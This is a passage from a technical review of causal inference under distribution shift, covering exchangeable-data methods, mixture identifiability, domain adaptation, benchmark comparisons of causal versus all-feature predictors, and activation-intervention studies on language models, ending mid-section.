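Even without dates or an order, we may know which rows belong together, such as two patients of the same doctor. *Causal de Finetti* (Guo, Tóth and colleagues, 2022) shows what this grouping can reveal, starting from exchangeable data, whose joint distribution stays the same when we reorder the rows. By de Finetti's theorem, the rows of an infinite exchangeable sequence behave as if a hidden parameter was drawn once at random and each row was then drawn independently from the distribution with that parameter.

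The causal version concerns pairs (x_n, y_n), where n numbers the rows. It assumes that once we know the x values of some rows, the x value of another row tells us nothing more about their y values. The joint distribution of N rows then has the form

∫∫ [p(y_1 | x_1, ψ) p(x_1 | θ) × … × p(y_N | x_N, ψ) p(x_N | θ)] dμ(θ) dν(ψ)

Here θ determines the distribution of the cause, ψ determines the mechanism of the effect, and μ and ν describe how the two parameters vary between environments. θ and ψ are independent, which makes the principle of independent mechanisms a statistical claim that can be tested against data.

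For example, suppose that 20% of people smoke in half of all towns and 60% in the other half. In every town, 30% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have some disease. We know that Anna and Ben live in the same town, but not which one. If Anna smokes, Ben's risk is 20%, and if she doesn't, it is about 17%, because whether she smokes is evidence about which kind of town they live in. Once we know that Ben smokes, his risk is 30% whether or not Anna smokes. This is what we expect if smoking causes the disease.

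If the disease caused smoking instead, Anna's smoking would not help us predict Ben's disease once we knew whether Anna was ill. But among pairs in which Anna is ill, Ben's risk is 20% if she smokes and 17% if she doesn't. We can therefore infer the causal direction from pairs of neighbours, but not from individual rows.

Guo and colleagues prove that such data identify the whole causal graph, for any number of variables, if there are no hidden confounders, faithfulness holds and every mechanism varies between environments. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms* relaxes the last requirement for two variables, so that it is enough for either the distribution of the cause or the mechanism of the effect to vary, as in the example, where only the smoking rate differs.

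We don't need to know which environment each row came from, but we must know that at least two rows came from the same one. Splitting up the pairs and shuffling the rows makes them independent draws from the pooled distribution again. Researchers who study language models can group texts even more closely by writing pairs that differ in a single respect.

Guo and colleagues' algorithm needs a very large number of environments. With two rows from each, it approached 100% accuracy for two variables in simulations that went up to 4,000 environments. They used 10,000 environments for graphs with three variables and 100,000 for graphs with four. The algorithm ignores any further rows from the same environment, so one that used them might need fewer environments.

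Dependent changes would make the method fail. If wealthy towns have both fewer smokers and earlier diagnoses, whether Anna smokes helps predict Ben's diagnosis even when we know that Ben smokes. The test would then reject the true direction.

### Restricting the form of the mechanisms

When nothing links the rows, the remaining option is to restrict what each environment can look like. The pooled density of M environments is

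p(x) = w_1 × p(x | θ_1) + … + w_M × p(x | θ_M)

where w_m is the share of rows from environment m and θ_m are its parameters. *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* treats the recovery of these weights and parameters as a problem of mixture learning. It is solvable only if no other weights and parameters give the same p(x). Mixtures of biased coins fail this requirement. Finite mixtures of Gaussians meet it, apart from the order in which we list the components.

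Once we have recovered the components, we can treat them as labelled environments. In the earlier example where s and u both differed between environments, we could show that X1 causes Y using labels and the assumption of fixed functions, which Montagna also makes. If we know that the data are Gaussian within each environment, the pooled data determine both covariance matrices, so the same reasoning works without labels. But it rests on two strong assumptions, fixed functions and Gaussian data. If the noise is heavy-tailed instead, the method may split a single environment into two.

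Many algorithms for mixtures of causal graphs lack even this kind of guarantee. Kumar and colleagues, whose own theorem covers linear Gaussian models, note that earlier methods came with no proof that they found the right components. These include some that alternate between guessing each row's component and re-estimating the components. Another guarantee held only if the true parameters were randomly perturbed before the data were drawn. More practically, Saeed and colleagues suggest clustering the rows using the variables that their method flags as changing.

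*Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) allows a more complicated mixture, in which the world switches between hidden states, each with its own causal graph. The paper proves that the states are identifiable except for their names, and that allowing for more states than exist does no harm. It crucially assumes that a graph learned from the pooled data includes every direct link that exists in any state. This assumption fails if, for example, a binary feature matches the target 80% of the time in one state and 20% in another equally common one, because the feature and target are then independent in the pooled data and the link disappears.

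Another approach looks only for the differences that matter for a decision. In *Synthetic Potential Outcomes and Causal Mixture Identifiability*, Mazaheri, Squires and Uhler (2025) group people by how they would respond to an intervention, not by how similar their measurements are. Ordinary clustering might merge two groups of patients who have similar symptoms but respond differently to a drug. The method relies on higher-order moments, which describe how several variables vary together, and assumes that a single hidden class influences all the observed features.

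### Unlabelled data from the new environment

A hospital that wants to adopt a model usually has data on its own patients but does not yet know the outcome Y, such as who will fall ill. In *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions*, Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues (2017) look for features that will have the same relation to Y at the new hospital as in the old data. They assume that faithfulness holds, that moving to the new environment does not directly affect Y, and that every conditional independence involving Y in the old data also holds in the new data.

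Suppose the old data come from regions with different tobacco taxes, which nothing else in the data influences, and tests show that:

- the tax is correlated with cancer
- the tax is independent of cancer given smoking
- the tax is independent of weight loss given cancer.

The tax then affects cancer only through smoking. There is also no hidden confounder of smoking and cancer, because one would make the tax and cancer correlated among people with the same smoking habits. The last result shows that weight loss is not a cause of cancer. So the new hospital's cancer rate can differ only through smoking, and the relation between smoking and cancer will hold there too.

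It would be simpler to use any predictors whose relation to cancer was stable across the old regions, but that relation may not hold in a new environment that changes a different mechanism. For example, smoking and weight loss together also have a stable relation to cancer in the old regions, because the tax doesn't change how cancer affects weight. The new hospital might change that effect, for instance by feeding its patients better.

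Magliacane and colleagues automate this reasoning. Their algorithm ranks subsets of features by accuracy on the old data, and a theorem prover checks whether each subset must have a stable relation to Y. The algorithm uses the first subset that passes and makes no prediction if none does. In 200 simulated problems with three variables, it made a prediction in 121. It beat ordinary feature selection when the shifts were large, but seemed to do worse when they were small. On blood measurements from mice with different genes disabled, it made no prediction in 170 of 1,000 tasks and did no better than ordinary selection in the rest. There were only about ten mice per disabled gene, so the independence tests had little data. The algorithm could also handle only about seven variables on a laptop.

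Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, prove a general limit on what unlabelled data can settle. They consider a set of candidate feature maps, functions that extract features such as shape or colour from the raw data. A useful map has three properties:

- It is source-preserving, meaning that it keeps all the information needed to classify the old data as well as possible.
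- It is contracting, meaning that it places every new example close to some old one.
- It is Bayes-unifying, meaning that old and new examples it places close together have the same best label.

They assume that at least one candidate has all three. Old data can show whether a map is source-preserving, and unlabelled new data can show whether it is contracting. Whether it is Bayes-unifying depends on the new labels.

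Suppose that in the old data, every 0 is red and every 1 is green, so shape and colour both predict the label perfectly. If the new digits are all blue, colour is not contracting, and shape must be the right feature. If the new digits are red and green but half of them have the opposite colour, shape and colour are both still contracting. They now predict different labels for half the digits, and the new images don't show which prediction is correct.

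Their theorem generalizes this. If some map is source-preserving and contracting but not Bayes-unifying, then every learning algorithm fails on some labelling of the new data that is consistent with the old data and with the assumption that a good map exists. On that labelling, the algorithm's error exceeds the lowest possible error by a fixed amount with at least a fixed probability, however large the samples are. Conversely, if every source-preserving and contracting map is also Bayes-unifying, an algorithm can succeed given enough old data and unlabelled new data.

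A modest number of new labels can make identification possible when unlabelled data alone cannot. Bhattacharjee and colleagues bound the number needed by a measure of how complex the set of maps is. If the maps select K of d candidate features, this measure is at most K × log d, so raising d from 100 to 10,000 only doubles that limit.

### The substitutes compared

| Information supplied | What it can identify | Key assumption |
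|---|---|---|
| An auxiliary variable, such as time or location | The direct causes of the target | The variable adds nothing about the target once we know the causes, but changes how every spurious feature predicts it, whatever other features the model uses |
| A measured feature that is independent of the target | Features with a stable relation to the target | Faithfulness, and a final model that cannot use the independent feature |
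| The time of each row | The links in the causal graph and many of their directions | One graph throughout, with hidden confounders that depend only on time |
| The order of the rows, with hidden regimes | The regimes, and which relations change between them | Regimes that last for many rows |
| Groups of two or more rows from the same environment | The whole causal graph | Mechanisms that vary independently, and no hidden confounders |
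| A restricted form for each environment's distribution | The separate environments, and then whatever labelled data would reveal | The restriction is true, for example that each environment is Gaussian |
| Unlabelled data from the new environment | A predictor that works there | Every feature map that passes the tests possible without new labels also gives old and new examples the same labelling rule |

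## Tests on real datasets, and why using every feature often wins

To test whether causes help with prediction in new environments, researchers can ask experts which features are causes, train one model on those and another on every feature, and compare the two in a new domain. This requires no method for finding causes from data. Nastl and Hardt ran this test on a large scale, and the models that used every feature predicted better.

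### Sixteen prediction tasks

The tasks are classification problems from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen come from TableShift, a benchmark of tabular datasets that divide naturally into domains, such as regions, schools or types of insurance. In each task, Nastl and Hardt trained models on some domains and tested them on another.

They sorted the features using published research, advice from government institutions and the help of a medical practitioner:

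- A causal feature almost certainly affects the target, and it is hard to argue that the target affects it.
- The arguably causal features include all the causal ones, plus features that affect the target but may also be affected by it, and features that plausibly affect it.
- An anti-causal feature is almost certainly an effect of the target, and it is hard to argue for the reverse.

For diabetes, the causal features were education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Body mass index, diet and exercise were only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure and past strokes were anti-causal.

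| Task | What separates the domains | All features | Causal | Arguably causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | US region | 23 | 4 | 15 | 3 |
| Unemployment | Education | 26 | 11 | 21 | 3 |
| Voting | US region | 54 | 8 | 36 | none |
| Diabetes | Race | 25 | 4 | 17 | 6 |
| Hypertension | Body mass index | 18 | 5 | 14 | 2 |
| Hospital mortality | Type of insurance | 7,491 | 5 | 1,445 | none |

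For each task and set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained 12 kinds of model, or 23 if there were several training domains, and tried 50 settings for each kind. They chose the settings by accuracy in the training domains, then compared the best results for each set of features across all kinds of model. They trained 42,000 models for the main results and another 460,000 for further checks.

| Finding | Tasks |
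|---|---|
| All features gave the best accuracy in the new domain, up to error bars | 16 of 16 |
| Arguably causal features were at least as accurate there as causal ones, up to error bars | 16 of 16 |
| All features had a significantly smaller shift gap than causal ones | 7 of 16 |
| All features and arguably causal ones had indistinguishable shift gaps | 15 of 16 |
| Adding anti-causal features improved accuracy in the new domain | 5 of 5 |

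"Up to error bars" means some differences were too small to be sure of. But causal features didn't clearly predict better in the new domain in any task.

Nastl and Hardt were surprised to find that anti-causal features improved models that already used the causes. On their own, these features predicted no better than a constant guess in the training domains, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain.

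In the running example, for instance, if the only thing that changes is s, the variance of the cause X1, then the effect X2 is an unstable predictor on its own but a stable one when used with X1.

Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, make a similar point about diagnosing heart disease from an electrocardiogram. Body mass index affects both the disease and the electrocardiogram. If only the distribution of body mass index changes, predictions from both features stay valid, while predictions from the electrocardiogram alone generally do not. In one simulation, the signal rose with the disease in one group of patients and fell with it in another. A model without the group as an input did worse than chance when the second group grew from 40% of patients to more than 80%. But adding a feature that merely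 correlates with the disease can make predictions less robust if that correlation changes.

Nastl and Hardt also tested methods that look for stable relations automatically. On the eight tasks with enough training domains, IRM, V-REx and three similar methods never did better than standard models trained on the arguably causal features. ICP reported causes in only one of six tasks. The PC algorithm, which infers a graph from conditional independences, did so in four of 14, and some of its answers were clearly wrong, such as listing weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment.

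### Exceptions and limits

In the hospital mortality task, the model using causal features had a smaller shift gap than the model using all features, but only because it essentially predicted the majority class for everyone. Models using causal features did this in seven of the 16 tasks.

Such a model's shift gap depends only on how common the outcome is in each domain. If 80% of people are healthy in the training domain and 60% in the new one, a model that always predicts "healthy" loses 20 percentage points of accuracy. If the shares are reversed, it gains 20. In those seven tasks, the shift gap is therefore weak evidence about whether the causes had a stable relation to the target.

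The other exception was ASSISTments, where the task was to predict whether a student using an online learning tool would answer a question correctly. Removing the feature for the skill being tested, such as rounding, improved accuracy at new schools, although the skill clearly affects whether the student answers correctly. The mix of skills differed greatly between schools, so the models may have had too few examples of the skills common at the new schools to estimate their effect, even if that effect was the same at every school.

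Some features could also have been sorted wrongly. To check this, Nastl and Hardt removed each causal feature in turn and added other features one at a time to the arguably causal set. They also tried 500 random subsets of features in each of 14 tasks. No subset did significantly better than using every feature, except for subsets in ASSISTments that left out the skill feature.

These checks cover errors in one feature better than errors in many. If each feature had an even chance of inclusion, about four of 500 random subsets for the income task would contain all four causal features and none of the three anti-causal ones. For diabetes, which has four causal and six anti-causal features, the expected number would be about 0.5.

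A more basic problem is that the strict definition leaves out many likely causes. Education and occupation clearly affect income, but Nastl and Hardt counted them as only arguably causal because income can also affect education and choice of work. So the causal set for income contained only age, sex, race and place of birth. The minimax theorem requires all the direct causes, and gives no reason to prefer a model that uses only some of them.

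### Later evidence on both sides

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) argue that these datasets do not test the theory. They examined income, public health insurance and voting, the three tasks where models using only causal features had trailed furthest behind models using every feature. The relation to the target changed most for many supposedly causal features, such as race and place of birth in the income task, and hardly changed for many non-causal ones. A model that uses every feature therefore benefits from the stable non-causal ones.

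This explains the result, but it is also evidence against the hypothesis, since the non-causal features shifted less. Machlanski and colleagues conclude instead that either the causal labels were wrong or there were hidden confounders. They also object that Nastl and Hardt did not check whether features were stable before counting them as causal, but selecting causal features for their stability would make the hypothesis true by definition.

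Another possible explanation is that Haavelmo's result applies to all the direct causes together, while Machlanski and colleagues looked at the features one by one. A single cause can look unstable because another cause is distributed differently, as with class size in California.

Some newer papers report benefits from causal information. *CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds new features by combining existing ones, for instance by multiplying or dividing them. The system first estimates a causal graph and sorts the features into direct causes, indirect causes and others. Three reinforcement learning agents then choose which groups to combine and how, and they receive a bonus for using likely causes.

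CAFE did significantly better than the strongest competing method on 14 of 15 datasets. In the best case, its performance fell a quarter as much under distribution shift as that of a similar system without causal information. Because CAFE never excludes the non-causal features, its results support using causal information as a guide and are compatible with the finding that discarding them is harmful.

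CAFE may also treat features as causes when they are not. Its default method for estimating the graph assumes linear relations and no hidden confounders. The method minimises a squared error that depends on the units of measurement, a weakness it shares with VarSortRegress.

*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses causal selection more directly. Its model, cDEEP, predicts whether an intensive care patient will develop one of six outcomes, such as sepsis or acute kidney injury, within 24 hours. The model learns a causal graph during training and predicts each outcome using only the variables that the graph shows as its direct causes.

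They split records of about 187,000 patients by age, training it on patients aged 75 or younger and testing it on those 76 or older. They report that it generalised better to the older patients than several existing methods, including some designed for distribution shift.

But some of the selected variables are not causes in the sense used here. The inputs for kidney injury include creatinine, which doctors use to diagnose the condition because it rises when the kidneys fail. The inputs for acute respiratory distress syndrome include blood oxygen, which falls because of the disease. Both are early signs of illness that appear before the recorded outcome, so they help predict it. cDEEP's success is therefore evidence for selecting a smaller set of informative variables, but not specifically for selecting causes.

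Nastl and Hardt mention other cases where causal information might help. In one, models trained on hospital records from 2001 and 2002 became much less accurate when the hospital changed its information system in 2008. They stayed fairly accurate if experts first grouped the raw measurements into clinical concepts, for example by treating different records of the same biological quantity as one feature. This may support causal modelling if the concepts correspond to causes, but the models may have stayed accurate only because the concepts kept their meaning when the codes changed.

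### Mild shifts

Using every feature may often win because the shifts in these datasets are too weak to cause harm. In the running example, the causal predictor X1 always has a loss of 1. It beats (X1 + X2)/2 only if t, the noise variance of the effect, exceeds 3. Changes in s do not affect this comparison.

A model with more features can withstand an even stronger shift. Suppose Y has k effects instead of one, and each equals Y plus independent noise of variance 1. Ordinary training then gives the cause and each effect a weight of 1/(k + 1). If the noise variance of every effect rises to t, the loss is

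(1 + kt)/(k + 1)²

which stays below 1 until t exceeds k + 2. If the variance rises for only one effect, the loss is (k + t)/(k + 1)², which stays below 1 until t exceeds k² + k + 1. With ten effects, the two thresholds are 12 and 111.

The model is less robust when Y's effect on X2 weakens. Suppose a hospital feeds its patients better, so that X2 = cY + N(0, 1) with c below 1. With s = 1, the loss of (X1 + X2)/2 rises above 1 once c falls below about 0.38. The loss is 1.5 if the relation disappears (c = 0) and 3.5 if it reverses (c = −1).

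Machlanski and colleagues show the effect of a reversal in a simulation with the equation

Y = aX + s(b · R) + N(0, 1)

Here X is the causal feature, R is a list of features they call non-causal, a and b are fixed weights, and s is now a switch rather than a variance. In training, s is 1. The model with all features does better if s stays at 1 in the test data, and the model with only X does better if s changes to −1. But if the equation describes how Y arises, the features in R also cause Y, and changing s changes the mechanism that produces Y. The simulation shows that a reversed correlation is harmful, but not that non-causal features are more likely to have one.

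Kostin and colleagues give a clearer example, with two causes and two effects:

- X1 and X2 are independent, with variance 1
- Y = X1 + X2 + noise
- X3 = Y + noise
- X4 = Y + noise

All noise terms have variance 1. The new environment adds a constant δ to X1, X2 and X3, but does not change the mechanism of X4. Predictors trained in the old environment have these losses in the new one:

| Features used | Loss | Loss at δ = 1 | Loss at δ = 3 |
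|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1/3 + δ²/9 | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| Both causes and the stable effect, X4 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both causes | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| X1 only | 2 + δ² | 3.00 | 11.00 |

Using every feature is better than using only the two causes until δ exceeds about 2.4, more than twice the standard deviation of the noise. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, even a strong shift favoured the causal features only when it affected the anti-causal features alone.

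This explanation is compatible with the hypothesis, since the causes can have a more stable relation to the target and still predict it less accurately. But mild shifts alone do not explain why, in seven tasks, the causal models lost significantly more accuracy in a new domain. If all the causes were among the features and their relation to the target were stable, we would expect these models to lose less. Some of these shift gaps may come from models that just predicted the majority class.

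### Domains that reweight one another

Domains may also differ mainly in what kinds of people they contain. In the running example, a change in s alone turns the old distribution into

P_new(X1, Y, X2) = [P_new(X1)/P_old(X1)] × P_old(X1, Y, X2)

The new data are the old data with a different weight on each value of X1. People with the same values of X1 and X2 have the same distribution of Y in both environments, so the best predictor using both features is also the same.

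As a possible explanation for their results, Nastl and Hardt observe that if all domains are positive reweightings of one another, the classifier with the lowest error in one domain also has the lowest error in the others. A model that comes close to this classifier in the training domain would also do well elsewhere, whether or not its features are causes.

This requires the weights to depend only on the features. If they can also depend on the target, a change in how common a disease is counts as reweighting too, and the best classifier can change. In the earlier cough example, the best guess for a person with a cough is "healthy" if less than 11% of the population has the disease, and "ill" if more do.

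The example also shows that a classifier can remain the most accurate one in a new domain even though P(Y|X) has changed considerably. When the share of people with the disease rises from 1% to 5%, a person with a cough becomes about four times as likely to be ill, but the best guess is still "healthy". A test based on probabilities would detect this change and be more useful to a doctor deciding whom to examine further.

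If domains differ only by reweighting on the features, Haavelmo's result still holds, but P(Y | all features) is as stable as P(Y | causes). There is therefore no reason to discard the non-causal features, and stability can't identify the causes.

### Missing causes and hidden confounders

The table above suggests another explanation, which is that non-causal features partly make up for a missing cause. The model that uses only X1 has a higher loss than the model with all four features for every value of δ. X1 is a cause of Y, but its relation to Y changes when the other cause, X2, shifts. The non-causal features help because they carry information about Y that X1 does not.

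ICP can return such an incomplete set. Kostin and colleagues consider two training environments that differ only in X1. ICP then reports X1 alone, which is correct but incomplete, and the resulting predictor has unbounded loss if X2 shifts later.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where the missing cause is a hidden confounder, which affects both the features X and the target Y. If the confounder's distribution differs between environments, then P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) can all change together. In the paper's simulation, Y increases with X within every environment but decreases with X in the pooled data, so a regression on X alone learns the wrong sign. Adding summary statistics of X for each environment, such as its mean, recovers the correct sign.

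A small example shows why non-causal features can help. Let H be exposure to hazards at work, which the hospital does not record, and let Z be hearing loss, which is common in noisy industrial jobs but has no effect on lung disease:

- H = m + N(0, 1)
- X = H + N(0, 1)
- Y = X + H + N(0, 1)
- Z = H + N(0, 1)

X is exposure to smoke and Y is the severity of the disease. The average hazard, m, is 0 in the training environment and may differ in a new one.

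| Predictor | Loss | Loss at m = 0 | Loss at m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true effect of smoke, X | 2 + m² | 2.00 | 11.00 |
| The best predictor from X in training, 1.5X | 1.5 + m²/4 | 1.50 | 3.75 |
| The best predictor from X and Z in training, (4X + Z)/3 | 4/3 + m²/9 | 1.33 | 2.33 |

Hearing loss improves the prediction in the training environment and improves it even more in the new one. Under the mild-shift explanation, by contrast, the advantage of using all features disappears as the shift grows. The larger improvement in the new environment can explain why models with all features sometimes had smaller shift gaps as well as higher accuracy.

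The benefit depends on the relation between Z and H staying the same. If m stays at 0 but a noisy new concert hall adds a constant d to everyone's hearing loss, the predictor that uses Z has a loss of 4/3 + d²/9. It does worse than the predictor without Z once d exceeds about 1.2.

Nastl and Hardt's data contain likely examples of such features. They removed non-causal features one at a time, and for some features this noticeably lowered accuracy in the new domain. In the income task, these included marital status and insurance through an employer, which they describe as signs of a person's social and economic circumstances. In the sepsis task, removing the hospital lowered accuracy, perhaps because different hospitals treat patients with different risks.

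Reddy and colleagues also compared the three sets of features on datasets from the same benchmark. The table gives average accuracy in the new domains, over five random choices of settings:

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| GroupDRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
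| V-REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

For gradient-boosted trees, the most accurate method, going from causal to arguably causal features raised accuracy by 6.8 percentage points, and adding the remaining features raised it by only 0.3. The trees' shift gap fell from 11.3 to 8.1 points in the first step and hardly changed in the second. With three of the five methods, the arguably causal features did slightly better than all features. This suggests that the strictly causal models did badly mainly because they lacked important causes. However, the arguably causal features may also include effects of the target, so some of the gain may not come from causes.

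The theory that Reddy and colleagues offer is less convincing. They write Ŷ for the model's prediction, φ for the features it extracts and E for the environment, and I(A; B) for the mutual information between A and B. They claim that if a hidden confounder affects both X and Y, and either X causes Y or Y causes X, then

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ; Y | E) − I(φ; Y | Ŷ)

The first term on the right measures how informative the features are within each environment, and the second measures the information the prediction doesn't use. They conclude that models should learn relations specific to each environment instead of a single stable one.

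The same equation always holds with I(φ; Y) in place of I(φ; Y | E). So the claim requires features to be exactly as informative about Y in the pooled data as within environments, which is not generally true. For example, if everyone in one town smokes and is ill, and nobody in another town of the same size smokes or is ill, then smoking provides one bit of information about illness in the pooled data but none within either town. Even if the claim were true, a relation specific to one environment would not help in a new one unless the features revealed how the new environment differed.

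To show that hidden confounding is common, Reddy and colleagues estimated the shift in each of the four distributions on eight datasets and found that all four had changed. But all four can change without a hidden confounder. In the running example, they change when s and t change together, even though every common cause is measured.

Their estimates for P(Y|X) can't be right either. They measure this shift as I(Y; E | X), the information that the environment adds about the target once we know the features. For seven datasets the estimate was between 1.88 and 2.13, but a binary target has at most one bit of information, or 0.69 nats. We can instead calculate the quantity from the other three estimates, since

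I(Y; E | X) = I(Y; E) + I(X; E | Y) − I(X; E)

If those estimates are roughly right, the shift is about 0.02 for unemployment and 0.05 for food stamps, so the domains in each of these tasks may be close to reweightings of one another. The shift is much larger for hypertension (0.24) and public health insurance (0.42).

The way the benchmark splits the data may explain the large values. The insurance task separates people with and without disabilities, and a disability can itself make someone eligible for public insurance. The hypertension task separates people by body mass index, which affects blood pressure. In both tasks, the variable used to split the data probably acts directly on the target, which violates the condition for Haavelmo's result. A model trained on one group also can't learn about effects that appear only in the other. For example, nearly everyone in the group without disabilities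 should report no difficulty seeing or thinking, so a model trained on that group can't learn how these difficulties affect insurance. Machlanski and colleagues found both of these causal features to be unstable.

Missing causes and hidden confounders don't contradict the theoretical claim about the full set of causes. But most applications need the causes in a given dataset to have a more stable relation to the target than its other features do, and missing causes and hidden confounders count against that hypothesis. It is also easy to propose a hidden confounder after a causal model has failed. Reddy and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o to list possible confounders, such as each state's economic policies in the food stamps task. The list can help researchers choose variables to measure, but it isn't evidence that those variables caused the shift.

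### Choosing with a few labelled examples

We rarely know in advance whether a shift will be strong enough to justify discarding features. A few labelled examples from the new environment can help us decide. Kostin and colleagues study how many examples are needed when causal knowledge provides K candidate predictors, each trained in the old environment on a different set of features.

The answer depends on the margin Δ, the difference in loss between the best candidate and the others in the new environment. With enough data from the old environment, their method can reliably find the best candidate if

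Δ is greater than about log(K)/n

where n is the number of labelled examples from the new environment. The result also requires linear models, bounded data, a best candidate that is close to the best possible linear predictor, and a minimum number of examples that grows with the number of features.

The method first fits a new model to half of the labelled examples and rejects every candidate whose predictions are too far from that model's. It then uses the other half to combine the remaining candidates into a single predictor, and rejects any that are too far from the combination. It repeats this second step until it rejects no more candidates. If the first step rejects every candidate, the method uses the new model, which protects against a poor list of candidates.

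Choosing the candidate with the lowest error on the labelled examples can require a much larger margin, about √(log(K)/n). With ten features, there are 1,024 possible subsets. If the margin is 0.1, then ignoring constant factors, the method of Kostin and colleagues needs about 70 labelled examples, and choosing by lowest error needs about 700.

They also prove that with two candidates and n below some constant divided by Δ, no algorithm can reliably avoid an additional loss of at least Δ/8. In their example with two causes and two effects, the margin between using all features and using the best stable set is the difference between 1/6 and δ²/9. At δ = 1.2 this margin is less than 0.01, so choosing correctly takes on the order of 150 examples, but the wrong choice adds very little loss. At δ = 3 the margin is 0.83, and a handful of examples may be enough.

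Simulations of this example gave similar results. With four labelled examples, the method did well when the shift was small or large, but often kept bad candidates when the shift was moderate. With eight, it did much better at moderate shifts. Its performance at moderate shifts got worse as the number of candidates grew, so knowing part of the causal graph helped by shortening the list.

The theorem doesn't explain why causal features did badly in Nastl and Hardt's tests, where models had no labelled data from the new domain. A shortage of training data probably doesn't explain most of those results either. In the income task, for example, the validation set alone had 121,154 rows. The theorem neither supports nor undermines the hypothesis that causes shift less. It shows that causal knowledge is worth having when the wrong features would lead to clearly worse predictions.

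Some real datasets may have no stable subset of features. Kostin and colleagues also tried to predict the activity of one gene from nine others, using data from an undisturbed system and three interventions. No subset of the nine passed the invariance test, which they attribute to many unmeasured variables in the cell. With no causal knowledge to narrow the options, their method had to start from all 512 subsets.

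## Causal features inside language models

In the previous sections, a causal feature was a direct cause of the target in the world. In research on language models, a feature is a pattern in the model's activations, the thousands of numbers it computes internally for each piece of text, and it is causal if changing it changes the model's output. Researchers can test this directly by editing the activations and checking whether the output changes. This allows a cleaner test of the hypothesis, because they can identify the causal features in one experiment and use a separate one to find which features remain useful when the data change.

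### Intervening on activations

Suppose we ask a model whether a $9 item is priced between $5 and $8. It might check separately whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one. To find where the model stores the result of the second check, we also ask it whether a $6 item is priced between $2 and $7, where both checks succeed. We copy part of the activations from this run into the first. If that part holds the result of the second check and nothing else, the model should now answer yes to the first question. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, compare this to debugging, where a programmer pauses a program and overwrites one variable with its value from another run.

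A language model usually spreads such a result over many numbers. Distributed alignment search therefore learns a subspace, a small set of directions in the activations. If the columns of R are these directions, the edit is

new h = h_base + R Rᵀ (h_source − h_base)

where h_base and h_source are the activations from the two runs. Training adjusts R until the edited runs give the answers that the supposed algorithm predicts.

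Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a successful edit to a model's activations shows only that changing them is enough to change the output. Those activations may not be necessary for the output, and other activations might have the same effect.

### Predicting when a model is right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether causal features help to predict if a model's answer is correct. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and five tasks:

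- PriceTag, the question about prices described above
- indirect object identification (IOI), where the model has to work out which of two people receives something
- RAVEL, a set of factual questions
- MMLU, multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects
- UnlearnHP, a test of following instructions.

Each task had a familiar version and two shifted ones, which for example changed the currency format, the language or the wording. These changes made the model less accurate but did not affect how to solve the task. The study compared four kinds of predictor:

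- A confidence score is based on the probability that the model gives to its own answer.
- A correctness probe is a linear classifier trained on activations from right and wrong answers.
- Counterfactual simulation copies the causal variable from a new question into several questions that the model answered correctly, and checks whether the outputs change as the algorithm predicts. If they don't, the model probably failed to compute the variable for the new question.
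- Value probing trains a classifier to read the variable's value from its subspace. If no value is clearly the most likely, the method predicts a wrong answer.

The measure was the AUROC, here the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one. Counterfactual simulation raised the average by 13.84% over prior baselines and was best in eight of the ten shifted settings. The table shows four of them, with the best version of each method:

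| Shifted setting | Confidence | Probe on the last word of the prompt | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, new currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| IOI, new language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| MMLU, distracting text added | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| UnlearnHP, new wording | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Some of this advantage comes from extra knowledge about the task. On PriceTag, counterfactual simulation reached 0.86 only when it was given a way to extract the answer from the output. A version that compared only the first few words reached 0.62, no better than the confidence score.

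A fairer test of the hypothesis uses the same kind of probe on different activations. Averaging the results of Huang and colleagues over the five tasks gives:

| Activations that the probe uses | Familiar settings | Shifted settings | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal variables | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Last word of the prompt | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Background (outside the causal variables) | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.05 |

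The causal variables gave the best predictions in both settings, which supports the idea that causal features are more reliable under shift. But predictions from the background activations worsened the least, so a rule that picked the features with the smallest drop would have picked those activations. Their drop was small because their predictions were worse to begin with, as with the poor classifiers with small shift gaps in earlier sections.

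In any case, the results are not evidence for the minimal-shift criterion, because nobody used stability to find these causal variables. Earlier studies had proposed an algorithm for each task and confirmed it, at least in part, through interventions. The shifts also did not change the correct way to solve each task, much as Haavelmo's result requires the target's mechanism to stay the same.

A feature that causes an answer does not necessarily cause it to be correct. Some features in the model's early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted its correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these features easily whether or not it answers correctly.

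### A second test, on computer code

Campos and colleagues applied both causal methods to models that judge whether their own programs are correct. The task was to predict when the model's verdict was right. Predictors trained on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) then had to work on another:

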